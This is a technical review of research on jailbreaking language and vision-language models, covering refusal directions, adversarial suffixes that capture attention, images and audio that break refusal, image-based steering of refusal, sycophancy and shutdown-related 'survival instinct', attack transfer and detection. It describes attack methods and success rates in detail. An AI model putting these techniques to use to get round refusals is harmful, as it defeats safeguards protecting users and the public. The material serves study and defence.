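Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for every layer and every token position between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They tested each vector on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. Because they selected the refusal direction by its effects on behaviour, the average difference at some other layer may work much less well.

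With the vector added, Gemma 7B refused even to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the poses might strain the body. Ablation had little effect on most models' scores in general knowledge, science and arithmetic, but scores on a truthfulness test fell by one to four points in the largest model of each family.

How well ablation disables refusal depends on the model and its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). When Arditi and colleagues built ablation into the weights of Llama 2 7B, attacks succeeded on 79.9% of harmful requests without the model's default system prompt but on only 22.6% with it. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. Llama 2 may have another route to refusal that its system prompt activates. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction might represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal.

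### Suffixes that capture attention

An adversarial suffix is the closest text equivalent of an image that is universal across prompts. It is a string of mostly meaningless characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix in Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests. Without a suffix, the activation at the last prompt token had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length hardly changed the similarity, while the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level for harmless requests.

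The paper then examined the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less. An attention head's weights add up to one, so any attention the suffix gains comes from the rest of the prompt.

This kind of attention capture can look like steering. Suppose every harmful request adds 4r to the last token's activation through these heads, where r is the refusal direction. If an attack cuts the heads' attention to the request by three quarters, the activation shifts by −3r. That shift would pass the tests for agreement, addition, removal and alignment, although the attack added no vector of its own. Testing harmless requests could distinguish the two. A steering vector of −3r would shift their activations too, whereas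 attention capture would barely change them along r, because these heads add little of r on harmless requests.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied attention capture on a larger scale. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse.) They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, optimising each on a single request, and measured each suffix's universality as its success rate across 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of requests, and the strongest on 20–60%. Blocking attention from the suffix to the few formatting tokens just before the answer made nearly all successful attacks fail. Copying the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one usually made the failed one succeed.

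To measure how strongly a suffix captures attention, they take the total attention output Y at the last prompt token and the part Y_S that comes from the suffix, and compute

dominance = (Y_S · Y) / ‖Y‖².

If Y is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1) to it, the suffix's dominance is the dot product of the two vectors divided by Y's squared length, which is 12/16, or 0.75. The scores for all the tokens add up to one. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance at layer 20 was 0.55. The trend also held among attacks that ended in refusal, so compliance alone doesn't explain it.

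A correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation in universality unexplained, and direction may account for some of it. Ben-Tov and colleagues found a similar relationship when they measured each suffix's contribution along a fixed difference-in-means direction between successful and failed attacks. A strong suffix may both capture attention and, through it, push activations in a shared direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not determine how that direction relates to the refusal direction.

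They also tested an intervention on attention that uses no direction. Among the contributions from the user's message to the formatting tokens, they reduced the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1, and scores on two standard benchmarks fell by about two points or less. Image tokens compete with the request for attention in the same way, so an image could also weaken refusal by this route.

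### Harm and refusal can come apart

A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned collection. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used these features to study the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the ten features closest to the refusal direction in each layer, then kept the 20 overall with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the answer. Reversing the sign of these features made the models comply with harmful requests.

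Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven kinds of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven searches, while others were specific to topics such as drugs or violence. Reversing the common features broke refusal more effectively, so they call these the refusal features and the others the harm features. Reversing the harm features roughly halved the activity of the refusal features in both models. Reversing a much larger set of random features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Recognising harm evidently helps to trigger refusal but is a separate step.

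Jailbreaks act mostly on the second step, refusal. Yeo and colleagues compared plainly worded harmful requests with versions reworded to sound innocent. When the rewording succeeded, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama, while the harm features were 49% and 10% less active. When the rewording failed, the refusal features were only 18% and 10% less active.

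A toy model with one coordinate for harm and one for refusal illustrates the effect on the alignment test. The average harmless request is at (0, 0), a refused harmful request is at (1, 1), and a successful jailbreak is at (1, 0). The difference in means between harmful and harmless requests points along (1, 1), while the jailbreak moves the activation along (0, −1). The cosine between these directions is −0.71, although the attack removes refusal completely. Ablating the (1, 1) direction from a refused request gives (0, 0), which also has no refusal component, so a single direction can control refusal even when two features are involved.

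The real number of dimensions could be higher than these experiments suggest. Yeo and colleagues considered only features near the known refusal direction, so they would have missed any that point elsewhere.

### The jailbreak-related shift

Images can weaken refusal even without an attack. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that adding a blank image to harmful requests raised LLaVA-1.5's jailbreak rate by 28%. The requests came from HADES, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with images.

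Wei and colleagues plotted LLaVA's last-token activations for harmless requests, harmful requests it refused, and harmful requests it answered. The first principal component separated harmless from harmful requests, and the second separated refusals from jailbreaks, much as in the toy model. LLaVA's harmful answers often included warnings about illegality or danger. The researchers conclude that the model still detects the harm but fails to refuse.

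They define a jailbreak direction d as the difference between the average activation on jailbroken requests and the average on refused ones, scaled to length one. If h(x) is the activation with the image and h(x′) the activation for the same request without it, the jailbreak-related shift is

s(x) = (h(x) − h(x′)) · d.

This is the part of the image's effect that points from refusal towards compliance. Their defence subtracts s(x)d from the last token's activation when the model starts to answer, at each layer where the cosine between the image's whole shift and d exceeds 0.2. That cosine is usually above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. At a cosine of 0.3, the component along d accounts for only 9% of the shift's squared length, so most of the shift is orthogonal to d.

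Removing that small part restores most refusals. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeed on LLaVA-1.5 when harmful requests are paired with a related picture and the harmful keywords in print.

| Removed from the activation | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.9 | 81.4 |
| Half of the jailbreak-related shift | 46.2 | 52.5 |
| All of it | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Equal amount along a random direction | 84.2 | 81.7 |

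Wei and colleagues also took harmful requests that LLaVA had refused and added d at the average size of the jailbreak-related shift in successful jailbreaks. This turned 79.9% of the refusals into jailbreaks, and adding half as much turned 67.7%. A random direction never turned more than 1.6%. Shih and colleagues, by contrast, had to make their steering vectors dozens of times longer than the natural change. Removing d barely affects scores on ordinary visual questions, and directions computed from other benchmarks work nearly as well as the one from HADES.

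Wei and colleagues don't report the cosine between d and the refusal direction, which would show whether d is the refusal direction reversed, but one of their comparisons bears on the question. As they describe it, an earlier defence called ShiftDC removes the part of the image's shift that lies along the difference between harmful and harmless text requests. Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction from a similar difference. On LLaVA, ShiftDC lowered the jailbreak rate only to 72.9% on HADES and 45.7% on MM-SafetyBench, where it had an advantage because its harmful examples came from that benchmark. If the methods are otherwise comparable, the images work only partly through the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the difference between refusing and complying matters more.

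### The shift that any image causes

Yin and colleagues audited 15 cases, three layers in each of five VLMs. They took harmful requests that each model refuses as plain text and measured how adding a harmless image or a jailbreak image changes the activation. In their main case, layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5 7B, the average changes for the two kinds of image had a cosine similarity of 0.95.

The shifts on individual requests agreed less closely. For harmless images, their mean cosine with the average direction was 0.68. If all the shifts had the same length, one fixed vector would reproduce 0.68 squared, or about 46%, of an image's effect.

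Yin and colleagues tested whether this shared direction causes the loss of refusal by subtracting it at one layer. For each request, they scaled it to the length of the shift that a harmless image causes. In the main case, refusals on 63 held-out requests rose from 16% to 62%, while subtracting a random direction of the same length left them at 16%. Subtracting the shared direction raised refusals clearly more than subtracting the random one in 13 of the 15 cases, and both exceptions were at the earliest layer tested. The effect grew with depth in every model, reaching 54 to 79 percentage points at the latest layer tested.

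The 62% figure is less reliable than it looks, because two other runs gave much lower results. One at the same layer gave 35%, and one on 40 requests gave 32.5%. Yin and colleagues attribute the 35% to mixing the requests used to compute the direction with the held-out ones, but that would normally improve the result.

How Yin and colleagues count refusals matters even more. For their main figures, they counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained a typical refusal phrase. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, it counted 81–95% of them as refusals before any intervention, because it included deflections and softer refusals. By the language model's count, subtracting the direction raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 41 by the phrase count. It still outperformed the random direction in 13 cases. The direction influences refusal,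 but much of the measured gain may come from turning vague answers into explicit refusals.

Subtracting the shared direction seems to raise refusals mostly by steering the model towards refusal, and only a little by undoing what the jailbreak image did. In the main case, a jailbreak image's shift had an average cosine of 0.62 with the shared direction. If jailbreak and harmless images caused shifts of equal length, subtracting 0.62 of that length would cancel the component along the shared direction, and subtracting more would overshoot. Jailbreak images tend to cause longer shifts, so exact cancellation may require subtracting somewhat closer to the full length. In the run with 40 requests, subtracting three quarters of the length raised refusals only from 10% to 17.5%, while subtracting twice the length raised them to 72.5%.

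### Overlap with the text refusal direction

Yin and colleagues also computed a direction from text-only requests that the model had either refused or answered. Subtracting this direction increases refusal, so it must point from refusal to compliance, the reverse of Arditi and colleagues' direction. The cosine between this text direction and the average image shift was positive in all 15 cases, ranging from 0.17 to 0.65 with a mean of 0.35. Random vectors would typically give about 0.01 to 0.02. An ordinary image therefore moves the model somewhat towards compliance, but at a cosine of 0.35 the text direction accounts for only about 12% of the average shift's squared length.

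Yin and colleagues put the probability that all 15 cosines would be positive by chance at about 1 in 33,000. This calculation treats the three layers from each of the five models as independent, which they aren't. Counting each model once gives 1 in 32. The overlap is still convincing because the cosines are far above the level expected for random vectors.

The audit compares this text direction with the image shift and three other candidates. The table gives the average rise in refusals across the 15 cases, in percentage points. Its figures come from the run in which the main case reached 35%.

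| Intervention | Rise in refusals |
|---|---|
| Subtract the average image shift | 21.9 |
| Subtract the text direction ("CMRM-like") | 17.1 |
| Subtract the difference between jailbreak and harmless image shifts ("ShiftDC-like") | 25.9 |
| Tell the model to ignore the image | 26.7 |
| Subtract a random direction | −1.0 |

The average shifts for jailbreak and harmless images are nearly parallel, but subtracting the small difference between them restores refusal at least as well as subtracting the large part they share. If two equally long shifts have a cosine of 0.95, their difference is about a third as long as either shift, and the audit scales it up to the full length of a shift before subtracting it. The benefit depends heavily on the model. Subtracting the difference raised refusals from 21% to 90% at the latest layer of Qwen2-VL but lowered them from 26% to 17% at the earliest layer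 of Pixtral.

The two papers describe the earlier defences CMRM and ShiftDC differently. According to Wei and colleagues, CMRM subtracts the shift that a blank image causes, which resembles the audit's first row more than its second. They describe ShiftDC as a projection onto a text direction, which does not match the audit's third row either. The audit reports almost no loss of ordinary performance from its CMRM-like direction, whereas Wei and colleagues found that CMRM halved LLaVA's score on a test of open-ended visual questions. Results for CMRM or ShiftDC in one paper are therefore weak evidence about the method of the same name in the other.

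The directions did not transfer between models. LLaVA-1.5 13B and Pixtral 12B both have 5,120-dimensional activations, but their average image shifts were almost perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.04. Subtracting one model's direction from the other's activations restored no refusals. This is not evidence against a shared mechanism, because separately trained networks can represent the same thing in different coordinates.

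### What sets jailbreak images apart?

Yin and colleagues argue that jailbreak images differ from harmless ones mainly in how far they push activations along the shared direction. Some of their probe results support this. They score each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random jailbreak image above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe given only the activation's component along the shared direction averaged 0.66, compared with 0.59 for one given only the length of the component perpendicular to it.

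But the first probe is poor, and it scored below 0.5 in two of the 15 cases. Probes given the whole activation averaged 0.988, and did equally well after Yin and colleagues removed the shared direction. Nearly all the information needed to recognise a jailbreak image is therefore available elsewhere in the activation. The average directions for the two kinds of image almost coincide, so size distinguishes the images better than average direction does, but a particular combination of the remaining dimensions does far better than size.

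That combination may have little to do with refusal. One of the audit's benchmarks, FigStep, presents harmful requests as typed text inside an image, so a probe could succeed just by detecting text in the image.

### Few of these images are optimised

This evidence is limited mainly because most of the images are not adversarial perturbations. They break refusal through what they show, such as printed instructions or a picture related to the request. The audit uses 11 attack settings from four benchmarks but doesn't list the settings, so the number of optimised images is unclear. HADES includes images optimised using a model's gradients, but it supplies only 99 of the 887 cases that Yin and colleagues pool by benchmark, and some of those 99 may not be optimised.

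Wei and colleagues tested optimised images separately. Removing the jailbreak-related shift reduced the success rate of the gradient-optimised HADES images from 76.1% to 11.3% on LLaVA and from 58.2% to 2.6% on ShareGPT4V. However, each of these images also contains a related picture and printed keywords, which on their own succeeded 84.9% of the time on LLaVA and 71.7% on ShareGPT4V. The optimised part added no measurable success, so the defence may be stopping only the effect of the picture and keywords.

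The same problem affects their one universal perturbation, a patch covering the top quarter of the image. They optimised and tested it on the same 100 HADES examples. It succeeded on 79% without the defence and 12% with it, but these examples also contained pictures and keywords that usually break refusal by themselves. They then optimised new patches with full knowledge of the defence, adding a penalty for large shifts along d. These succeeded between 6% and 14% of the time. An attacker who knows the defence could reuse the original patch and succeed 12% of the time, so the 6% result suggests that the optimisation was not finding the strongest available attacks.

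ASTRA's fixed vector, which stopped most optimised images on Qwen2-VL, is better evidence that such images share a direction. But that vector came from attacked images, so it doesn't show whether these images use the direction behind ordinary refusals. A cleaner experiment would start with a neutral photograph that leaves the model's refusals intact and add a perturbation that breaks them, as Bailey and colleagues did. One could then measure how much of the shift between the two versions lies along d or the text refusal direction, and test whether removing that part from new images restores refusal.

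### Sounds that carry speech

Optimised inputs could also break refusal by carrying a message, and the best evidence for this comes from audio. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) attacked SALMONN, a language model that accepts audio and text. They altered recordings to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences when given no text prompt. They then paired the altered recordings with harmful prompts that the model normally refuses.

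The attacks were universal across prompts and succeeded up to 65% of the time on the kind of prompt closest to the 66 sentences. Some were also universal across recordings. A one-second burst of noise, optimised on four recordings and placed before a fifth, worked on 28% of prompts on average.

SALMONN processes speech with an encoder from Whisper, a speech-recognition system, so Gupta and colleagues could use Whisper to transcribe the altered sounds. Whisper first transcribed one music clip as "Perfect Love", but within 100 optimisation steps the transcript had turned into first-person statements of bigotry, although people hear no such words in the clip. The transcripts of other clips also became hostile, often beginning with "I". Attack success sometimes peaked when the transcript was most unpleasant. If the sounds encode hostile speech, that would explain why they work across prompts,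 because hostile speech makes a hostile response more likely whatever the prompt.

The message isn't always necessary, though. When Gupta and colleagues limited the changes to make them hard to hear, the transcripts stayed the same as for the original recordings, but the attacks succeeded 7–40% of the time. The low end is no better than random noise, which succeeded 8% of the time, but 40% is well above it. These sounds must affect the language model through something that doesn't appear in the transcript, which could be a steering direction.

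The choice of target probably contributed to the hidden speech. A recording of someone making derogatory remarks is a natural way to get a model to produce more of them. An attack meant only to make the model begin its answer with "Sure" might find a different solution.

An encoded message can also work by shifting activations along a direction. If the audio encodes a hostile first-person statement, it might shift the model's activations at later text tokens away from refusal in much the same way for every prompt. To test this, one could apply the averaging test for encoded messages to the audio tokens and, separately, restore the refusal component at the last prompt token. If each change stopped the attack, the audio would be carrying a message that breaks refusal by shifting activations along the refusal direction.

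## Can an image reproduce a steering vector, and does it work on other models?

In *VISOR* (2025), Phute and Balakrishnan chose a steering vector and searched for an image that changes a model's activations as adding the vector directly would. Most attacks on VLMs start instead from a desired output, such as a compliant answer, and don't specify the internal change. The follow-up, *VISOR++*, looks for one image that reproduces the effect of steering in two models at once.

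### Fitting an image to a vector

Phute and Balakrishnan first compute a difference-in-means steering vector s at each of several layers. They then run the model on a grey, slightly noisy image x₀ with several prompts q, and record the activation h near the end of each prompt. The new image x minimises the weighted average, over prompts and layers, of

‖h(x, q) − (h(x₀, q) + λs)‖².

The number λ sets the strength and sign of the steering. With two models, the average covers both, and each has its own steering vectors.

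The term in brackets is the activation the model would have with the grey image as input and the vector added. The loss reaches zero only if replacing the grey image with the new one shifts the activation by exactly λs on every prompt. Such a shift would have a shared fraction of 1 across prompts and point exactly along the known direction. The target is less simple when there are several layers. *VISOR++* also describes it as the activation recorded during a run with all the vectors added. In that case, a vector added at layer 5 also changes the target at layer 11.

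To measure behaviour, Phute and Balakrishnan give the model questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. If P₊ is the probability of that answer and P₋ the probability of the other, the score is the average of

P₊ / (P₊ + P₋).

For example, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.75. The score compares two prepared answers, so it doesn't measure what the model would write on its own.

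The tests use 128 questions on refusal, 300 on survival instinct (how a model responds to threats such as shutdown or file deletion), and 50 on sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). The table gives the scores from the revised version of *VISOR++* for images each made for a single model.

| Behaviour and model | No steering | Lowered: vector / image | Raised: vector / image |
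|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.643 | 0.334 / 0.417 | 0.934 / 0.831 |
| Refusal, IDEFICS2 | 0.520 | 0.300 / 0.231 | 0.817 / 0.940 |
| Survival, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.523 | 0.410 / 0.372 | 0.612 / 0.602 |
| Survival, IDEFICS2 | 0.456 | 0.313 / 0.344 | 0.625 / 0.675 |
| Sycophancy, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.691 | 0.394 / 0.393 | 0.726 / 0.698 |
| Sycophancy, IDEFICS2 | 0.755 | 0.367 / 0.394 | 0.756 / 0.756 |

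On LLaVA-1.5, the image achieves about 73% of the vector's effect when lowering refusal and 65% when raising it. On IDEFICS2, the image changes refusal more than the vector does in both directions. A system prompt meant to lower refusal does worse than either method, and it slightly raises LLaVA's refusal score, to 0.698. The survival scores are harder to interpret because *VISOR* defines a high score as complying with a shutdown, while *VISOR++* describes the positive direction as accepting shutdown in one place and as a stronger survival instinct in another.

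A single image fitted to both models lowered refusal to 0.353 on LLaVA and 0.290 on IDEFICS2, about as much as the vectors did. It had much less effect on sycophancy, with scores of 0.623 and 0.581, but Phute and Balakrishnan note that this optimisation had not fully converged.

The images hardly affect accuracy on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. LLaVA scored 49.2% with the joint images and 49.1% with random images, and IDEFICS2 scored 48.6% and 48.5%. But MMLU questions don't need a picture, so the test doesn't measure whether a model could still describe a photograph shown alongside the steering image.

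### How closely do the activations match?

Phute and Balakrishnan don't report in the main text of the two papers how far the activations remain from their targets after optimisation. A natural measure would be the remaining squared distance divided by ‖λs‖², which is 1 for the grey image and 0 for a perfect copy. Without it, similar scores are weak evidence of similar activations. For example, suppose λs is (3, 0) and the image shifts the activations on two prompts by (3, 2) and (3, −2). The measure is 4/9 for both prompts, but any behaviour that depends only on the first coordinate changes exactly as it would with the vector.

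The match seems imperfect. An exact copy would have the same effect as the vector, but the IDEFICS2 image lowers refusal by 0.289, while the vector lowers it by only 0.220. The extra effect must come from activations that differ from their targets, or from layers and positions that the loss doesn't cover.

The images do more than disrupt the model, though. Images fitted to s and −s move refusal in opposite directions, which general damage would be unlikely to do. The evidence would be stronger if an image fitted to a random vector of the same length as s left the behaviour unchanged.

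Phute and Balakrishnan let every pixel take any value, so each result is a complete image, not a small perturbation. Each image works across prompts, but they didn't try to find faint noise that produces the same shift when added to many different photographs.

The loss also covers only activations near the end of the prompt, so the image tokens could still encode a message, such as an instruction never to refuse.

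*VISOR* and *VISOR++* show that an image can stand in for a steering vector, but they don't show that attacks optimised on outputs shift activations in the same way. One could test this directly by optimising a second image on outputs alone until its refusal score equals the steering image's, then measuring how much of each image's activation shift lies along s.

### Steering vectors taken from text

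Reproducing a steering vector with a perturbation would be easier if the language model's existing directions also worked on image tokens. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* by adding vectors from text-only models to VLMs built from those models. In one demonstration, they showed PaliGemma 2 a plain yellow-orange picture and added a "red" direction from the text-only Gemma 2 to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the model's preferred colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

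They also made vectors for broader concepts, such as spatial relations and counting. Each vector was the average activation at words expressing the concept minus the average at other words in the same sentences. On 150 questions about spatial relations, adding the vector to the text tokens raised the smaller PaliGemma 2 from 76.0% to 83.3%, or 11 more correct answers. Adding it only to the image tokens gave 78.7%, and doing so did not improve the larger PaliGemma 2. The largest improvement was on a separate counting test, where Idefics3 rose from 59.8% to 94.0% with a layer and strength chosen on another benchmark. Across five such tests and three models, these vectors added 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.0 for the best prompt.

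So directions learned from text still work after a model has learned to process images, and at least some of them work on image tokens. This makes the steering account more plausible, but Gan and colleagues added the vectors directly and studied visual skills, not refusal. Their main comparison is with prompts and doesn't include random vectors of equal length as a control.

### Transfer to models the attacker never used

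Gemma 2's steering directions work in PaliGemma 2 because PaliGemma 2 was built from Gemma 2. The joint *VISOR++* image works on both LLaVA-1.5 and IDEFICS2, which have different vision encoders and language models. This doesn't show that the two models share a direction, because the loss includes separate steering vectors for each.

The joint image for lowering refusal reduced the score by only 0.02 on average, compared with a random image, on seven models that Phute and Balakrishnan had not used to optimise it. On the two models it was made for, it reduced the score by an average of 0.26 from the grey-image baseline. The largest effects on unseen models were in GPT-4 Turbo, where the survival score fell by 0.076 and the sycophancy score by 0.070. The drop in sycophancy is three or four answers out of 50, because the score for closed models is the share of examples that show the behaviour.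 Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, and Llama 3.2 became slightly more sycophantic.

Images optimised directly on harmful answers transfer no better. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues attacked more than 40 open VLMs. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for and worked across prompts. Images made for one model had little or no effect on the others, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, although sharing an encoder is often enough for untargeted attacks to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues also made images that jailbroke eight models at once. These took about as many optimisation steps as an image for one model and failed on every model outside the group.

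In these experiments, attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. One image made the model it was designed to attack give harmful and useful answers about 87.5% of the time. In copies trained on additional data, it raised the rate from about 15% to 40–60%. When training of the attacked model continued from one pass through the data to three, the rate fell to about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. An image designed to attack eight near-copies together worked almost perfectly on a ninth.

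Some VLMs have an extra first training stage that updates only the projector and keeps the language model fixed. Images made for a model without this stage never transferred to one that had it, even though both started from the same weights. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how image information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

They also suggest that the attacker has too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a typical vocabulary has roughly 10^100 options, while a 512×512 colour image has roughly 10^2,000,000. So many images break a given model that optimising against it does not favour those that also break another. This explanation doesn't involve steering directions.

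### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks on the input, which models share, from attacks on the activations, whose coordinates differ between models.

Suppose one network has activation h(x) and output w·h(x), and a second has activation Q⁻¹h(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, including any perturbed input. But adding a vector d to the activations changes the first output by w·d and the second by w·Qd. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and d is the most effective vector of its length for the first network, the ratio of the second effect to the first averages zero and typically has size 1/√H. With 4,096 dimensions, the second network typically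 gets about 1.6% of the effect, and half the time it has the wrong sign.

Suppose the first network's activation is (a, b) and its output is a. The second network stores the same numbers as (b, a) and outputs the second coordinate, so it also outputs a. Adding (1, 0) to both activations raises the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second's.

Experiments on real networks gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Universal pixel perturbations transferred between them, as is usual for classifiers, but vectors optimised at a hidden layer mostly didn't. They also optimised a soft prompt of 80 vectors to bypass refusals in language models. It failed on independently trained models but worked on many fine-tuned variants of the same Llama model. The average cosine between two models' activations on the same text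 was above 0.9 for the variants and below 0.05 for the independent models. The low values for independent models are consistent with the nearly perpendicular image shifts that Yin and colleagues found in two VLMs.

Gupta and colleagues argue that, for a language model in a VLM, text is the real input and an image acts more like an edit to the activations, so an altered image may not transfer to other models as an input would. Text suffixes did transfer between VLMs, although success on unseen models ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' image activations were dissimilar just after the projector but became similar by the last layer when two VLMs shared a language model. The attack transferred when Gupta and colleagues optimised the image's vectors after the projector instead of its pixels. This agrees with the two-stage result and suggests that the models diverge at the projector.

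Different coordinates alone can't explain why transfer fails, though. In the two-dimensional example, a pixel change that shifts the first network's activation by (1, 0) shifts the second's by (0, 1), and both outputs rise by 1. The change steers each network along a different direction, yet it transfers perfectly. For transfer to fail, the networks must also differ in how they turn the pixel change into activations.

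Poor transfer is therefore consistent with a model-specific steering direction, but it is not strong evidence for one, because attacks that work in other ways can also transfer poorly. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) studies images that make a model attend to the image more than the text. Images made for InternVL2.5 transferred poorly to three other VLMs, as did images from the attacks used for comparison. The paper suggests that another architecture may not preserve the attention pattern. A message encoded in one model's image tokens could also be unreadable to another model.

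### Stronger transfer in 2026

If excess freedom is the problem, constraining the image should help. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL while randomly moving, rotating and resizing it. They penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and rewarded answers close in meaning to the target, even if the wording differed. Their attack also rewrites each request to tell the model to list steps and begin with a set phrase, so the best control is the rewritten request without the image. The table gives percentage success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

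| Attack | Qwen2-VL (used to make the image) | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten request only | 10.2 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 2.1 |
| With an unconstrained image | 63.3 | 27.7 | 2.3 | 80.0 | 9.4 |
| With the constrained image | 72.7 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 92.9 | 30.0 |

The image adds almost nothing on LLaVA-1.6, which already complies with the rewritten text. On the other three unseen models, it raises the average success rate from 4% to 46%, but most of that gain disappears without the constraints. Three small commercial models complied 32% of the time under the full attack, compared with 20% for plain requests. Cui and colleagues don't give results for the rewritten text alone on those models, so it's unknown how much of that increase comes from the image.

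The constrained images contain patterns that look like text. Cui and colleagues argue that different VLMs recognise these patterns because they all learn to read text in pictures. If so, what transfers between models is closer to readable text than to a steering vector, though it could still act through each model's own refusal direction.

Perturbations can also transfer by targeting content that many vision encoders represent. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, used several open encoders to find faint noise that makes any photograph resemble a chosen target image, such as a cat. On new photographs, the noise beat the best earlier universal attack's success rate by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. The noise works across both images and models, but this only requires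 the encoders to recognise cats by similar visual features. Different photographs still need different activation shifts to reach the target, as in other attacks with a fixed target.

Some of the earlier failures may therefore be due to the search method. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that attacks transfer poorly because they use only the final layer of the model they are made on and so overfit to that model. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 52.3% and 68.9% on two commercial platforms, and interprets them as evidence that current models share an attack signal.

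Precise control still transfers less well. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) studies images that make a web-browsing agent carry out an attacker's command. The perturbation made the intended command more likely across versions of the same model, but across model families it shifted the models' confidence without reliably controlling what they did. Similarly, the *VISOR++* images moved some unseen models slightly in the intended direction but didn't produce the full behaviour.

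## Can perturbed inputs be detected from internal activations?

A defender who has no clean copy of a suspicious image has to detect an attack from the activations alone. How easily they can do so depends partly on whether the perturbation shifts the activations in a fixed direction.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a universal perturbation adds the same vector c to the activation on every image. We can then test for it using only the activation's component along c. The perturbation raises this component by the length of c and leaves its standard deviation across clean images, σ, unchanged. If the component is normally distributed and the detection threshold flags 5% of clean images, the test catches 91% of perturbed images when the shift is 3σ, but only 13% when it is 0.5σ. A real steering direction can therefore be hard to detect if clean images vary a lot along it.

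If the shifts lie in a subspace of k directions, in a different mixture for each image, the defender has to measure the component along each direction and add up the squares. Every extra direction also adds some of the ordinary variation between clean images. With a total shift of 3σ and the same 5% of false alarms, this test catches 85% of attacks for one direction, about half for ten and 16% for a hundred. (The figure for one direction is below 91% because squaring discards the sign.)

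If the shifts on different images point in unrelated directions, a test that measures activations along one fixed direction flags attacked images barely more often than clean ones. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 3σ typically has a component of only 0.05σ along any given line. The defender would need a different signal, such as features that change too much when the image is slightly blurred.

If a one-number test can't detect perturbed inputs, that is evidence against a large fixed shift in their activations. Detecting them doesn't confirm steering, though, because the test would also detect a perturbation that overrides the image and sends every activation to the same abnormal region.

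A detector for one perturbation may also miss others, since a network's universal perturbations can have little in common, as *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) noted. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), the first dedicated defence, worked on pixels instead of activations. It used synthetic perturbations to train a network that cleans images, then looked for signs of an attack in the pattern the network removed.

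### A one-number test in practice

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced a detector called NEARSIDE in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*. It scores each input by the component of its activation along an "attacking direction". They optimised noise on individual images to make LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 give harmful answers, and used 500 pairs of attacked and clean inputs per model for training. The attacking direction is the average difference between the paired activations at the last prompt token in the last layer. The detection threshold is halfway between the average scores of the attacked and clean training inputs.

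The table gives the percentage of attacks detected, then the percentage of clean inputs flagged, which is calculated from the published precision and recall. The training prompts came from HH-RLHF, so the other two rows show how well detection works on harmful text from new sources.

| Source of test prompts | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 78.2 / 9.4 | 99.6 / 0.8 |
| D-corpus | 88.4 / 0.4 | 63.2 / 1.0 |
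| Harm-Data | 43.0 / 1.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

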